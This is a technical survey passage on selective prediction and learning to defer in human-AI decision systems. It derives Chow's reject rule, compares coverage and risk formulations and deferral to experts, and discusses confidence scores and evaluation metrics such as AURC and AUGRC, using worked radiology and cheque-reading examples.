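# Learning to defer and selective prediction in human-AI decision systems

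## The parts of a system that can hand over a decision

Selective prediction and learning to defer are two ways of building a machine-learning system that does not have to decide every case itself. A selective classifier gives a label when its confidence is high enough and otherwise abstains, but it does not determine what happens to the case after that. A system that learns to defer also estimates how well an expert would do, and passes a case on when the expert is more likely than the system to be right. The expert may be a radiologist, a panel or a larger model. In *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, a survey of the field, Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) name medical diagnosis, credit scoring, predictive policing and the screening of job candidates as areas where giving no answer can be better than giving a wrong one.

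The idea goes back to *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (Chow, 1957), which treated character recognition as a decision problem with separate weights for an error, a rejection and a correct reading. For decades afterwards, most researchers added a reject option to one learning method at a time, and in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) found almost no theory of what such options could achieve in general. They adopted the name "selective classification" and studied the trade-off between how many cases a classifier answers and how often it errs. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced learning to defer in the preprint *Predict Responsibly* (2017, revised 2018), which put the second decision-maker into the training objective. Later work has largely kept that objective and looked for better ways to learn from it.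 For example, in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) leave the classifier fixed and learn only the rule for handing cases over.

### One X-ray, then a hundred

Suppose a screening programme takes a chest X-ray of a person who has no symptoms. The film enters the system as a list of numbers, the features, written $x$. The true label $y$ is 1 if the person has the disease and 0 if not, and nobody knows it yet. The classifier $f$ turns the features into a score between 0 and 1 for disease. This film scores 0.6, so the classifier labels it "disease", but with low confidence.

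The rejector $r$ then determines whether the system uses that label. In the simplest version that Madras and colleagues describe, the rejector has two thresholds. The system reports the film as clear if the score is at or below the lower threshold, reports disease if it is at or above the upper one, and sends the film to the radiologist if it is in between. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8, this film goes to the radiologist. When the thresholds are symmetric, as here, the rule is equivalent to requiring the classifier's confidence in its chosen label to be at least 0.8. Asymmetric thresholds allow a programme to guard more strongly against missed disease than against false alarms.

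The score is an attempt to estimate the posterior probability, the probability of a label given the features:

$$\eta(x) = P(Y=1 \mid X=x)$$

If 100 films had exactly the same features and 60 of them came from people with the disease, the posterior probability of disease would be 0.6. A classifier using only those features could label at most 60 of the 100 correctly. A radiologist might do better by checking last year's film or the patient's history. Madras and colleagues include this in their set-up by giving the human decision-maker extra data $Z$ that the model never receives.

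The remaining definitions need a batch of different films. The counts below are invented, and round on purpose.

| Confidence in the chosen label | Films | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 12 | 8 |

The 0-1 loss charges 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one:

$$\ell(y,\hat y) = \mathbf{1}\{\hat y \neq y\}$$

The classifier's total loss over the 100 films is 12, an average of 0.12 per film. This loss weights a missed tumour and a false alarm equally, which is poorly suited to a screening programme, but the formulas that follow work with any other loss.

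Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Writing $s(x)$ for the confidence, a calibrated classifier satisfies

$$P(f(X)=Y \mid s(X)=p) = p$$

for every value $p$ that it gives out. The table meets this exactly: of the 30 films with confidence 0.90, the classifier is right on 27. Real classifiers often miss it. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, in *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, point out that standard training aims at prediction and leaves calibration aside, and that the false confidence which results leads users to overrate the system.

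Coverage is the share of cases the classifier answers itself. With $r(x)=1$ for "hand over" and $r(x)=0$ for "answer",

$$\phi = P(r(X)=0)$$

A threshold of 0.8 leaves 80 films with the classifier, so coverage is 0.8. (Papers differ on the sign. El-Yaniv and Wiener use a selection function that equals 1 when the classifier answers, while Madras and colleagues use an indicator that equals 1 when it passes.)

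Selective risk is the average loss on the answered cases only:

$$R_S = \frac{E[\ell(Y,f(X))\,\mathbf{1}\{r(X)=0\}]}{\phi}$$

The classifier makes 4 errors on its 80 films, a selective risk of 5%. Raising the threshold to 0.95 cuts the selective risk to 1 error in 50 films, or 2%, at a coverage of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier decides all 100 films and the risk is 12%. Each threshold gives one point on the risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage.

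System accuracy counts everybody's answers. With $h$ for the expert's label,

$$A = P(r(X)=0,\ f(X)=Y) + P(r(X)=1,\ h(X,Z)=Y)$$

If the threshold is 0.8 and the radiologist reads 13 of the 20 remaining films correctly, the system gets 76 + 13 = 89 films right, one more than the classifier would alone. If the radiologist reads only 11 correctly, the total is 87 and the handover does harm. Coverage and selective risk are the same in both cases. A hospital that tracked only the classifier's own error rate would see it drop from 12% to 5% either way, and couldn't tell whether the handover had helped or done harm.

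A low posterior is only one reason to hold back an answer. Ruggieri and Pugnana distinguish ambiguity rejection, for cases close to the boundary between two labels, from novelty rejection, for cases unlike the training data. A child's X-ray is novel to a classifier trained on adults, but the classifier may well label it with a confidence of 0.98. Detecting such cases requires a separate measure of how unusual their features are. One healthcare system in Ruggieri and Pugnana's survey uses an outlier score to hold back predictions for patients younger than those in its training data.

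### Three problems with the same parts

An instruction to "abstain when unsure" is incomplete without a rule for balancing errors against coverage. Punzi and colleagues note that, without such a rule, a classifier with a reject option can remove all its errors by rejecting everything, or maximise its coverage by rejecting nothing. The literature has three ways of setting the balance, which researchers and buyers of these systems easily confuse.

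Abstaining at a fixed cost answers the question "is this label worth more than no label?" An error costs 1, an abstention costs $a$, and the system minimises

$$E[\ell(Y,f(X))\,\mathbf{1}\{r(X)=0\} + a\,\mathbf{1}\{r(X)=1\}]$$

With the 0-1 loss, each error adds 1 to the total loss, and each abstention adds $a$. If $a = 0.2$, answering all 100 films gives a loss of 12. Abstaining on the 20 least certain gives 8, with 4 from errors and 4 from abstentions, and abstaining on 50 gives 11, so abstaining on 20 is the best of the three. If $a$ is only 0.05, the losses become 12, 5 and 3.5, and the system should abstain on half the films. The optimal rule abstains whenever the probability of error exceeds $a$, but somebody has to choose $a$. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) observe in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that this is difficult when errors and rejections come in different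 physical units, such as a missed tumour and ten minutes of a radiologist's time.

A limit on selective risk or coverage removes the need to set a penalty for each abstention. One method sets the maximum acceptable selective risk and maximises coverage. With a maximum of 5%, the classifier answers 80 of every 100 films. The other method sets a minimum coverage and minimises selective risk. A clinic with time to read 20 of every 100 films sets the minimum at 0.8 and gets a selective risk of 5%.

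In theory, a risk ceiling or a coverage floor differs very little from a fixed cost. Franc and colleagues prove that all three lead to the same kind of rule. The classifier picks the label with the lowest expected loss, the rejector compares that loss with a threshold, and only the way of computing the threshold changes. The rejector may have to choose at random among cases that fall exactly on the threshold. With a risk ceiling of 3%, for instance, the classifier can answer the 50 surest films and about 7 of the 30 in the next group, chosen at random, since 1.7 expected errors in 57 films come to just under 3%. When scores vary continuously, ties have probability zero, so no random choice is needed.

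That proof assumes that the true probabilities are known, but in practice the formulations can give different results when the classifier's confidences are miscalibrated. Suppose the classifier reported confidences of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.85 for the three groups in the table, while getting the same films right and wrong. The order of the films has not changed, so a coverage floor of 0.8 still selects the same 80. However, a fixed cost of 0.2, applied to the reported confidences, now selects all 100, and the loss rises from 8 back to 12. An operator who can specify only a cost therefore needs trustworthy probabilities, but a trustworthy ranking is enough if the operator can specify a workload.

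Deferring to an expert answers a different question altogether: "who is likelier to be right about this film?" The fixed price of abstaining gives way to the expert's own loss, plus a charge $c$ for the expert's time if there is one:

$$E[\ell(Y,f(X))\,\mathbf{1}\{r(X)=0\} + (\ell(Y,h(X,Z)) + c)\,\mathbf{1}\{r(X)=1\}]$$

The radiologist read 13 of the 20 uncertain films correctly. Suppose ten of the 20 show old scarring, which an earlier film can confirm, and the radiologist is right on 9 of them. The other ten have a faint shadow behind the heart that the radiologist tends to overlook, and the radiologist is right on only 4. The classifier is right on 6 of each ten. A rejector that can use the features to tell the two kinds apart should hand over the scarred films and leave the shadowed ones to the classifier. The system then gets 76 + 6 + 9 = 91 films right, against 89 when it hands over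 all 20. But its selective risk rises from 5% to 8.9%, because the classifier now answers ten films on which it does badly, so judging the system as a selective classifier would make it look worse even though it gets more films right.

Madras and colleagues make the same point with melanoma. With a reject option, a model that is weak on non-pigmented tumours would pass them all to the doctor, but if the doctor is even weaker on them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. The paper also shows that if the expert's loss is the same on every case, the deferral objective becomes the fixed-cost one, so rejection is a special case of deferral. That assumption is hard to defend when the expert is a person. Punzi and colleagues worry that people may struggle with the same cases as the machine, and they report that nobody has thoroughly investigated how much a plain reject option helps when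 a model works with people.

Deferral also changes what counts as a good classifier. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a proof that a model trained to predict well on every case may be suboptimal once an expert takes some of them. The kinds of problem can also be combined. Their formulation of deferral includes a minimum coverage, the share of cases the model must handle itself, because experts have limited time.

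### Deferral and advice

In the systems so far, exactly one party decides each case. In many others described as human-AI collaboration, the model instead advises the human. The classifier labels every film, and the radiologist sees the label before deciding. Punzi and colleagues call this human oversight and treat it separately from abstention and deferral.

Under deferral, the radiologist's label is $h(x,z)$, a function of the film $x$ and whatever else the radiologist knows, $z$. Under advice, it is $h(x,z,f(x))$, because the radiologist also sees the classifier's output. In the example, the radiologist reads 20 films under deferral at a threshold of 0.8 and 100 under advice. Coverage under advice is zero because the classifier decides no cases by itself, so selective risk is undefined.

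When a system gives advice, the person's attitude towards it can also influence every decision. Punzi and colleagues describe two well-documented and opposite biases. People with algorithm aversion become more willing to overrule the system each time they notice a mistake, while people who over-rely on it accept its answers without scrutiny. Punzi and colleagues also cite a pilot study in which legal experts using a faulty system let recommendations based on irrelevant or random factors influence their decisions. Deferral prevents this influence only if the person does not see the classifier's output on the cases deferred to them.

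The founding paper blurs the boundary between advice and deferral. Madras and colleagues open with a judge who consults a risk score in a bail case, which is advice, but then model a system in which the judge's own view counts only when the model passes. They acknowledge that this is one possible description of a process that could be far more interactive. The difference matters when measuring such a system, because a radiologist's record on unaided readings gives an estimate of $h(x,z)$ that is no longer reliable once the hospital prints the classifier's score on the film.

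## Chow's rule for when to reject

In 1957, Chow published an exact solution for when to abstain if each abstention carries a fixed loss. Chow was then at the Burroughs Corporation, working on machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Worn print and electrical noise distort the signal, so a machine that must always name a character will sometimes name the wrong one. Chow's design adds a rejection channel to the character channels, computes the expected loss of each possible output, and chooses the output with the lowest. Different mistakes can carry different losses, since reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine.

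Researchers now use "Chow's rule" to mean the simpler case in which all errors carry the same penalty. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, returned to that case and worked out how the error rate changes with the rejection rate.

### Deriving the threshold

Let a correct label cost 0, an error 1 and a rejection $c$ (the penalty written $a$ in the previous section). There are $K$ possible labels, with posterior probabilities $\eta_k(x) = P(Y=k \mid X=x)$. Giving label $k$ has an expected cost of $1-\eta_k(x)$, the probability that the label is wrong. The cheapest label is therefore the one with the largest posterior. Rejecting costs $c$ whatever the true label is, so the system should reject when

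$$1-\max_k \eta_k(x) > c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \max_k \eta_k(x) < 1-c.$$

The total expected cost is an average over cases, so choosing the option with the lower expected cost in each case also minimises the total. If both options have the same expected cost, the system can take either.

Real costs can be converted to this scale. If a correct reading costs $w_0$, a rejection costs $w_r$ and an error costs $w_e$, then $c = (w_r-w_0)/(w_e-w_0)$. For a bank that spends 1 cent on a correct reading, 6 cents on a manual check and 51 cents on fixing a misread cheque, $c = (6-1)/(51-1) = 0.1$.

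With $K$ labels, the value of $c$ matters only below $1-1/K$. The $K$ probabilities sum to 1, so the largest is at least $1/K$, and the most probable label is wrong with probability at most $1-1/K$. If $c$ is higher than that, choosing this label always has a lower expected loss than rejecting. The limit is 0.5 for two labels and 0.9 for the ten digits. If a hospital sets $c = 0.6$ in a screening system with two labels, the system will never reject a case.

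In a hypothetical two-label system whose posteriors are exactly right, the largest posterior is 0.98 on 60% of cases, 0.85 on 30% and 0.60 on the remaining 10%.

| Cases answered | Coverage | Errors, as a share of all cases | Selective risk | Total cost at $c=0.1$ | Total cost at $c=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 9.7% | 9.7% | 0.097 | 0.097 |
| 0.98 and 0.85 | 90% | 5.7% | 6.3% | 0.067 | 0.077 |
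| 0.98 only | 60% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 0.052 | 0.092 |

At $c=0.1$ the threshold is 0.9, so the system answers only the highest-confidence group. Errors contribute 0.012 to the expected loss and rejections contribute 0.04. At $c=0.2$ the threshold falls to 0.8, and the system also answers the middle group. Doubling $c$ raises coverage from 60% to 90% and roughly triples the selective risk. At the 0.9 threshold, the classifier would have been right on 31.5 of every 40 rejected cases.

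### Error rates without labels

Chow's main result in 1970 was that the rejection rate, if one knows it at every threshold, determines the error rate. Let $\rho(t)$ be the share of cases the system rejects when a rejection costs $t$, and $e(t)$ the share of all cases it answers wrongly. (Dividing $e(t)$ by coverage gives the selective risk.) As $t$ rises, the system rejects less. The cases it starts to answer at a given $t$ are those with an error probability of exactly $t$, so each small drop in $\rho$ adds $t$ times that drop to the error rate. Summing the drops gives

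$$e(c) = -\int_0^c t\,d\rho(t).$$

In the example, the rejection rate $\rho$ drops by 0.6 at $t=0.02$, by 0.3 at $t=0.15$ and by 0.1 at $t=0.40$. Without using any labels, we can therefore calculate the error rate with no rejections as 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.097, which matches the table. The rejection rate also gives the lowest achievable total cost, which is the area under $\rho$ between 0 and $c$.

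Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, give the two-label version in a form that is easier to remember. If $w$ is the larger posterior, the error rate is the average of $1-w$ over all cases, counting rejected cases as zero. They also bound the rejection rate. Every rejected case has an error probability of at least $c$, so the rejection rate is at most the error rate without rejections divided by $c$. In the example at $c=0.2$, the bound is 48.5% and the actual rejection rate is 10%. The bound is loose, but it requires only the classifier's error rate without rejections.

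The relation also shows why rejection gets less effective the more it is used. At threshold $1-t$, one further rejection removes only $t$ errors on average, and $t$ falls as more characters are rejected. Chow illustrated the trade-off with two equally common characters whose signals follow normal distributions of equal variance. If the means are two standard deviations apart, the formulas give 15.9% errors without rejection, and 4.5% errors with 33.4% rejections at $c=0.2$. Avoiding about 11 errors in 100 characters therefore takes about 33 rejections, and the machine would have read about 22 of those characters correctly.

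Chow wanted to use a machine's rejections to estimate its error rate, because the machine can count its own rejections, while finding its errors requires people to inspect its readings, which is slow and expensive. Chow also proposed comparing the observed trade-off between errors and rejections with the one expected under the designer's assumptions, since a mismatch suggests that the assumed probabilities are wrong.

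The label-free estimate is accurate if the classifier's probabilities are calibrated, but it can be badly wrong if they aren't. An overconfident classifier rejects too few cases, and an estimate based on its rejections understates its error. For example, if the classifier reports 0.95 for the middle group but is right on only 85% of it, the estimated error rate is 6.7%, while the true rate is still 9.7%. Fukunaga and Kessell (1972), reprinted with both of Chow's papers in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), studied normal distributions whose parameters the designer has to estimate from data. They found that error estimates based on the rejection rate were too low, and that the method's performance depended on the number of design samples relative to the number of features.

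### One solution for three problems

Franc and colleagues also give the exact form of the rule that a fixed cost, a risk ceiling and a coverage floor have in common. Let $q(x)$ be the classifier's expected loss on a case with features $x$, which for the 0-1 loss is its probability of error. The system answers with probability

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } q(x) < \alpha \\ \nu & \text{if } q(x) = \alpha \\ 0 & \text{if } q(x) > \alpha \end{cases}$$

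and the three problems differ only in how they set $\alpha$ and $\nu$.

To see why, suppose a system rejects some cases with a low probability of error and answers equally many with a higher one. Swapping the two sets keeps coverage the same and lowers the expected number of errors, so the original rule was not optimal for a coverage floor. Under a risk ceiling, the same swap brings the selective risk below the ceiling, so the system can answer more cases. The best rule for either problem must therefore answer cases in order of expected loss, starting with the lowest, and reject all cases past some cutoff. With a fixed cost, the derivation above already gives this order, with $\alpha = c$.

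In the example, a coverage floor of 75% requires answering the whole 0.98 group and half of the 0.85 group, so $\alpha = 0.15$, $\nu = 0.5$, and the selective risk is 4.6%. With a risk ceiling of 5%, $\alpha$ stays at 0.15, but $\nu$ rises to 0.6 and coverage to 78%. A fixed rejection cost of 0.15 gives the same threshold, and any value of $\nu$ is then optimal because answering and rejecting the 0.85 group have the same expected loss. Without random selection among equally uncertain cases, the 5% ceiling allows only 60% coverage.

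Using a confidence threshold of 0.95 to meet a 5% risk ceiling is a mistake, because the threshold limits the error probability of every accepted case to 5%, while the ceiling limits only the average. The threshold leaves coverage at 60%, even though the ceiling leaves room for some cases with an error probability of 15% when very confident predictions bring the average down.

Chow had encountered the need for randomisation in 1970. In an example with two overlapping uniform distributions, every case in the overlap has the same posteriors, so a plain threshold either rejects 3/8 of all cases and makes no errors, or rejects nothing and errs on 1/8. Choosing at random which overlap cases to reject gives the reject and error rates in between.

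Chow's 1957 paper essentially defines the coverage problem for the 0-1 loss, as minimising the error rate at a given rejection rate, and includes a proof. Franc and colleagues, who were unaware of an earlier formal definition, prove theorems that also cover other losses and any fixed classifier, even a poor one. For a poor classifier, $q(x)$ must be the true expected loss of the labels it gives, which its stated confidence may not reflect.

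### When the posteriors are wrong

A trained classifier only estimates the posteriors, and the confidence scores of neural networks can be far from the true probabilities. An operator can adjust the threshold to compensate for errors that preserve the ranking of the cases, but a single threshold fails when the errors change that ranking.

Suppose a classifier is overconfident when it labels a film "disease" and underconfident when it labels one "clear". It reports 0.90 on a batch of disease labels of which 75% are right, and 0.70 on a batch of clear labels of which 85% are right. With $c=0.2$, the system should reject the disease labels and keep the clear ones, but a threshold of 0.8 does the reverse. No single threshold works, because any value low enough to keep the clear labels also keeps the disease labels. Separate thresholds of, say, 0.95 for "disease" and 0.65 for "clear" handle both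 batches correctly.

Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, proposed a separate reject threshold for each label. The classifier still picks the label $i$ with the highest estimated posterior, but the system rejects the case if that estimate is below the label's threshold $T_i$. Their algorithm starts with thresholds so low that it rejects nothing. It then tries raising each threshold in small steps and keeps the change that adds the most accuracy per extra rejection, until no change improves accuracy within the permitted rejection rate. The search may miss the best combination of thresholds.

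Class-wise thresholds were tested against Chow's single threshold on optical and radar remote-sensing images of farmland near Feltwell in England. Each pixel had to be assigned to one of five classes, such as sugar beet, stubble or carrots. Training used 5,124 pixels and testing used 5,820. For both a nearest-neighbour classifier and a small neural network, class-wise thresholds gave higher accuracy than Chow's threshold at rejection rates up to 20%.

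That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fumera and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same test pixels they used to report accuracy. Five adjustable thresholds will generally fit a given set of pixels better than one, even if they do no better on new pixels. The paper's general theorem guarantees only that some set of thresholds is at least as accurate as Chow's at any rejection rate, which setting them all equal already achieves. The stronger argument for class-wise thresholds comes from cases like the disease and clear labels, where the confidence errors differ by label. But these thresholds cannot correct a wrong ranking among cases with the same label.

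Even perfect posteriors can produce a result that an operator does not want. If a rare disease always resembles a common one, its posterior may never exceed 0.7. At $c=0.2$ the system will then never give that label, even though it is minimising the loss it was set. Chow's 1957 formulation lets the designer remedy this by assigning a higher loss to missing the rare disease than to other errors. Fumera and colleagues also cite Yau and Manry, who used class-wise thresholds to equalise error and rejection rates between classes.

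### Training a classifier to reject

The methods so far estimate probabilities first and then apply a threshold, but another approach builds the rejection cost into training. Herbei and Wegkamp (2006), in *Classification with reject option*, used statistical learning theory to study Chow's problem for two labels. They analysed both thresholds on estimated posteriors and classifiers that minimise the combined cost of errors and rejections on the training data. The problem is harder when more cases have posteriors close to $c$ or $1-c$, where a small estimation error can change the decision.

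Minimising that combined cost directly is computationally difficult because it jumps whenever a case moves between "answer" and "reject". Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008), in *Classification with a reject option using a hinge loss*, replaced it with a convex loss, on which an optimiser cannot get stuck in a false minimum. With labels $y$ of $-1$ and $+1$ and a score $f(x)$, their loss depends on $z = y f(x)$, which is positive when the score has the right sign:

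$$L(z) = \begin{cases} 1 - \frac{1-c}{c}\,z & \text{if } z < 0 \\ 1 - z & \text{if } 0 \le z < 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } z \ge 1 \end{cases}$$

At $c=0.2$, the loss is four times as steep on the wrong side of zero as on the right side. Moving the score from 0 towards $+1$ therefore lowers the expected loss only if the positive label is more than four times as likely as the negative one, that is, if its posterior is above 0.8. If both labels have posteriors below 0.8, the best score is 0, and the system treats scores near 0 as rejections. Minimising the expected loss over all possible scores thus reproduces Chow's rule. Losses with the same property for many labels came later.

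In this scheme, one score still determines both the label and the rejection. Cortes and colleagues (2016) instead trained a separate rejector alongside the classifier. The difference matters when the classifier is too simple to represent the true posteriors. For example, a linear classifier gives its largest scores to the cases furthest from its dividing line. If a faulty scanner produces unreliable films that fall far out on one side, the classifier will give its largest scores to films it should reject, while a separate rejector can learn to reject them.

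## Scoring how likely a prediction is to be wrong

Chow's rule requires the true probabilities, but a rejector without them can still meet a coverage floor if it has a confidence score $s(x)$ that correctly ranks cases by how likely the prediction is to be wrong. Researchers have proposed dozens of such scores, which differ in how much computation they need and which errors they miss.

### Five ways to score a prediction

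The last layer of a classification network produces one number per label, the logit $z_k$. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The softmax response is the largest class probability, $p_k$. It requires no extra computation because the network already produces it. It typically fails by being high when the prediction is wrong, and *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) describes one cause. The paper's main test network turns each image into 768 features. For small changes in these features, the softmax response depends on movement in only one direction of the 768-dimensional space, so an image can be unusual in the other 767 directions and keep the same high confidence.

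Monte Carlo dropout measures how stable a prediction is. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units of the network. If it stays on at prediction time, repeated runs on one film give different outputs, and their spread measures uncertainty. Three runs might give disease scores of 0.61, 0.60 and 0.59 for one film, and 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for another. Both average 0.6, but the second prediction is much less stable. Twenty runs take roughly 20 times the computation of one. All the runs share one set of trained weights, so they can all produce the same wrong label.

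An ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points and averages their probabilities. Five networks take about five times as much computation to train and run as one, and they may still share errors from their common training data. It is unclear how much ensembles improve the ranking of cases. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, cite work suggesting that the main benefit is better predictions. But Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, conclude that combining diverse models improves selective prediction more than recalibrating a single model does.

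SelectiveNet, which Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced in 2019, learns the score during training. The network has a prediction head and a separate selection head, which outputs a score for accepting each case. Training minimises the loss on accepted cases plus a penalty if coverage falls below a chosen target. This requires a new architecture and a full training run, and a selection head trained for 80% coverage may rank cases poorly at 50%. The selection head may also be unnecessary, because *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) cites a finding that the softmax response remains a strong score on networks trained this way after the selection head is discarded.

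Likelihood-ratio scores compare a new case with the classifier's past successes and failures. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best test between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are "this prediction is right" and "this prediction is wrong". If $p_c(x)$ and $p_w(x)$ are the densities of correctly and wrongly classified cases, the best score is their ratio. By Bayes' theorem,

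$$\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)} = \frac{P(\text{right}\mid x)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid x)} \times \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}$$

The last factor is the same for every case, so the ratio ranks cases by their probability of being right, as Chow's rule does. Only the method of estimating the ratio is new. One of Heng and Soh's scores, Δ-KNN, measures the distance $u$ from a case to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among correctly classified training examples, and the distance $v$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among misclassified ones. The score is $\log v - \log u$, which is positive if the case lies closer to the correctly classified examples. Another score, Δ-MDS, fits normal distributions to the two sets of examples.

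Δ-MDS and Δ-KNN both need labelled examples, including enough of the classifier's mistakes, but Δ-MDS needs more data. Heng and Soh combined each method with a logit-based score, then cut the labelled data to 1% of the original. Selective risk averaged over all coverages rose from 4.13% to 10.5% for the Δ-MDS combination, but only from 3.98% to 4.58% for the Δ-KNN combination.

The same theory supports a score that takes much less computation, the logit margin, which is the largest logit minus the second largest. When nearly all the probability falls on two labels, the odds of being right are about $p_1/p_2 = e^{z_1-z_2}$, so the margin ranks predictions in the same order as the odds.

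### Ranking and calibration

Suppose a classifier with ten labels handles five cases. The table lists them in order of the classifier's confidence, highest first, and the last column gives the selective risk if the system answers the case in that row and all those above it.

| Case | Confidence | Its square root | Prediction | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0.90 | right | 20% | 0 |
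| B | 0.64 | 0.80 | right | 40% | 0 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.70 | wrong | 60% | 1/3 |
| D | 0.36 | 0.60 | right | 80% | 1/4 |
| E | 0.25 | 0.50 | wrong | 100% | 2/5 |

Taking square roots raises every confidence, and the average goes from 0.51 to 0.70. The classifier's accuracy is 0.60, so it goes from underconfident to overconfident. But the order of the cases stays the same, and so does the risk-coverage curve. Any strictly increasing function preserves both. It can still change how many cases are above a fixed threshold. At a threshold of 0.6, the system answers two cases with the original confidences and four with their square roots.

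This works only if the same function applies to every case. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), the data came in five parts, each with its own calibration. Pooling the five sets of predictions mixed confidences on different scales, and according to the paper, the pooled result can differ noticeably from the average of the five separate results.

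Temperature scaling, a common calibration method, divides all logits by a constant $T$. When there are more than two labels, this can change how the softmax response ranks cases. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) gives an example of two images with probabilities (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) and (0.55, 0.23, 0.22). The softmax response ranks the first image higher. At $T = 0.5$, which doubles the logits, the top probabilities become 0.70 and 0.75, so the second image ranks higher. The logit margins are 0.43 and 0.87, and changing the temperature multiplies both by the same factor, so the margin ranks the second image higher at every temperature.

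Rabanser and Papernot cite earlier papers that disagree about whether calibration helps selective prediction. In their own experiments, temperature scaling improved calibration but not ranking. They compare classifiers with a perfect ranker, which would accept every correct prediction before any wrong one. For the five cases, a perfect ranker would reach 100% accuracy at 60% coverage, while the actual ranking reaches 67%. Such a gap comes partly from poor ranking and partly from ambiguous cases, noisy labels, a model too weak for the task, small samples, imperfect training and changes in the data.

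### One number for the whole curve

To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers often use the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). With $R_k$ for the selective risk on the $k$ most confident of $n$ cases,

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k$$

For the five cases, the AURC is (0 + 0 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 2/5)/5 = 0.197, and lower is better. A random order would average 0.40, the overall error rate. The best possible order, with both errors last, gives 0.13. The excess AURC is the actual value minus the best value, here 0.067. Researchers use it to compare rankings across classifiers of different accuracy.

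Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that AURC penalises confident errors far too heavily. An error in position $j$ counts in every $R_k$ from $k=j$ onwards, so its contribution to the area is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{j} + \frac{1}{j+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

With five cases, an error in first place adds 0.457 and one in last place adds 0.04. Moving an error from second place to first adds four times as much as moving it from fifth to fourth.

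As a result, AURC can favour the worse ranking. Suppose two scores rank ten predictions from most to least confident, and two of the predictions are wrong. One score puts the errors first and last, and the other puts them fourth and sixth. The first score correctly orders 8 of the 16 pairs of a right and a wrong prediction, and the second orders 7. Yet the second has the better (lower) AURC, 0.174 compared with 0.303.

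Traub and colleagues propose replacing selective risk with the share of all cases that the system answers wrongly, which they call generalised risk. Unlike selective risk, it does not divide by coverage, so one early error cannot push it to 100%. The area under this new curve is the AUGRC. For the five cases, generalised risk is 0, 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, and joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.12. The same number follows from

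$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

where $a$ is accuracy and AUROC is the share of right-wrong pairs in the correct order, here 5/6. In the ten-case example, AUGRC is 0.10 for the first score and 0.11 for the second, which reverses the verdict of AURC.

Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of them. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, AURC rated a Monte Carlo dropout score above one from a network trained to abstain, although the abstaining network was more accurate and its score ranked predictions better. This happened because of a few high-confidence errors, out of 446 in total, on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. AURC may therefore partly measure mistakes in the test labels.

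The case against AURC is weaker for an operator who will answer only the tenth of cases with the highest confidence. In the ten-case example, the score with the better AUGRC would give that operator only wrong answers. AUGRC also adds little to AUROC when the classifier is fixed. Accuracy is then constant, and *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) notes that the two metrics must therefore rank scores identically. Neither AURC nor AUGRC replaces a check at the intended coverage. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes how a method that does well at 50–70% coverage can have a favourable area under the curve and still miss more critical cases at 80%, as happened in a Monte Carlo dropout experiment.

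A test set gives only an estimate of the area for the whole population. Zhou and colleagues show that the population AURC is an average of the losses in which each case has weight

$$\alpha(x) = -\ln(1-G(x))$$

where $G(x)$ is the share of cases with confidence no higher than that of $x$. The weight is 0.69 at the median, 2.3 at the 90th percentile and 4.6 at the 99th, and it has no upper limit. The usual calculation from a finite sample is biased in general, but it converges to the true value as the sample grows. Zhou and colleagues also study an estimator that replaces $G(x)$ with the case's rank, counted from the least confident, divided by $n+1$. It always gives a lower result when there are errors. For the five cases it gives 0.175 instead of 0.197, and with thousands of cases the difference is usually negligible.

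### How the scores compare

Heng and Soh tested their scores on three classifiers. EVA is an image network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. CLIP matches images with text and was not trained on those labels specifically. For both, each figure below is an average over ImageNet and three mixtures of ImageNet with altered or newly collected images. DistilBERT, the third, rates Amazon reviews, including some from a shifted test set. All figures are AURC in percent.

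| Classifier | Softmax response | Logit margin | Best combination with a likelihood-ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA | 5.43 | 4.11 | 3.86 |
| CLIP | 11.5 | 7.39 | 6.43 |
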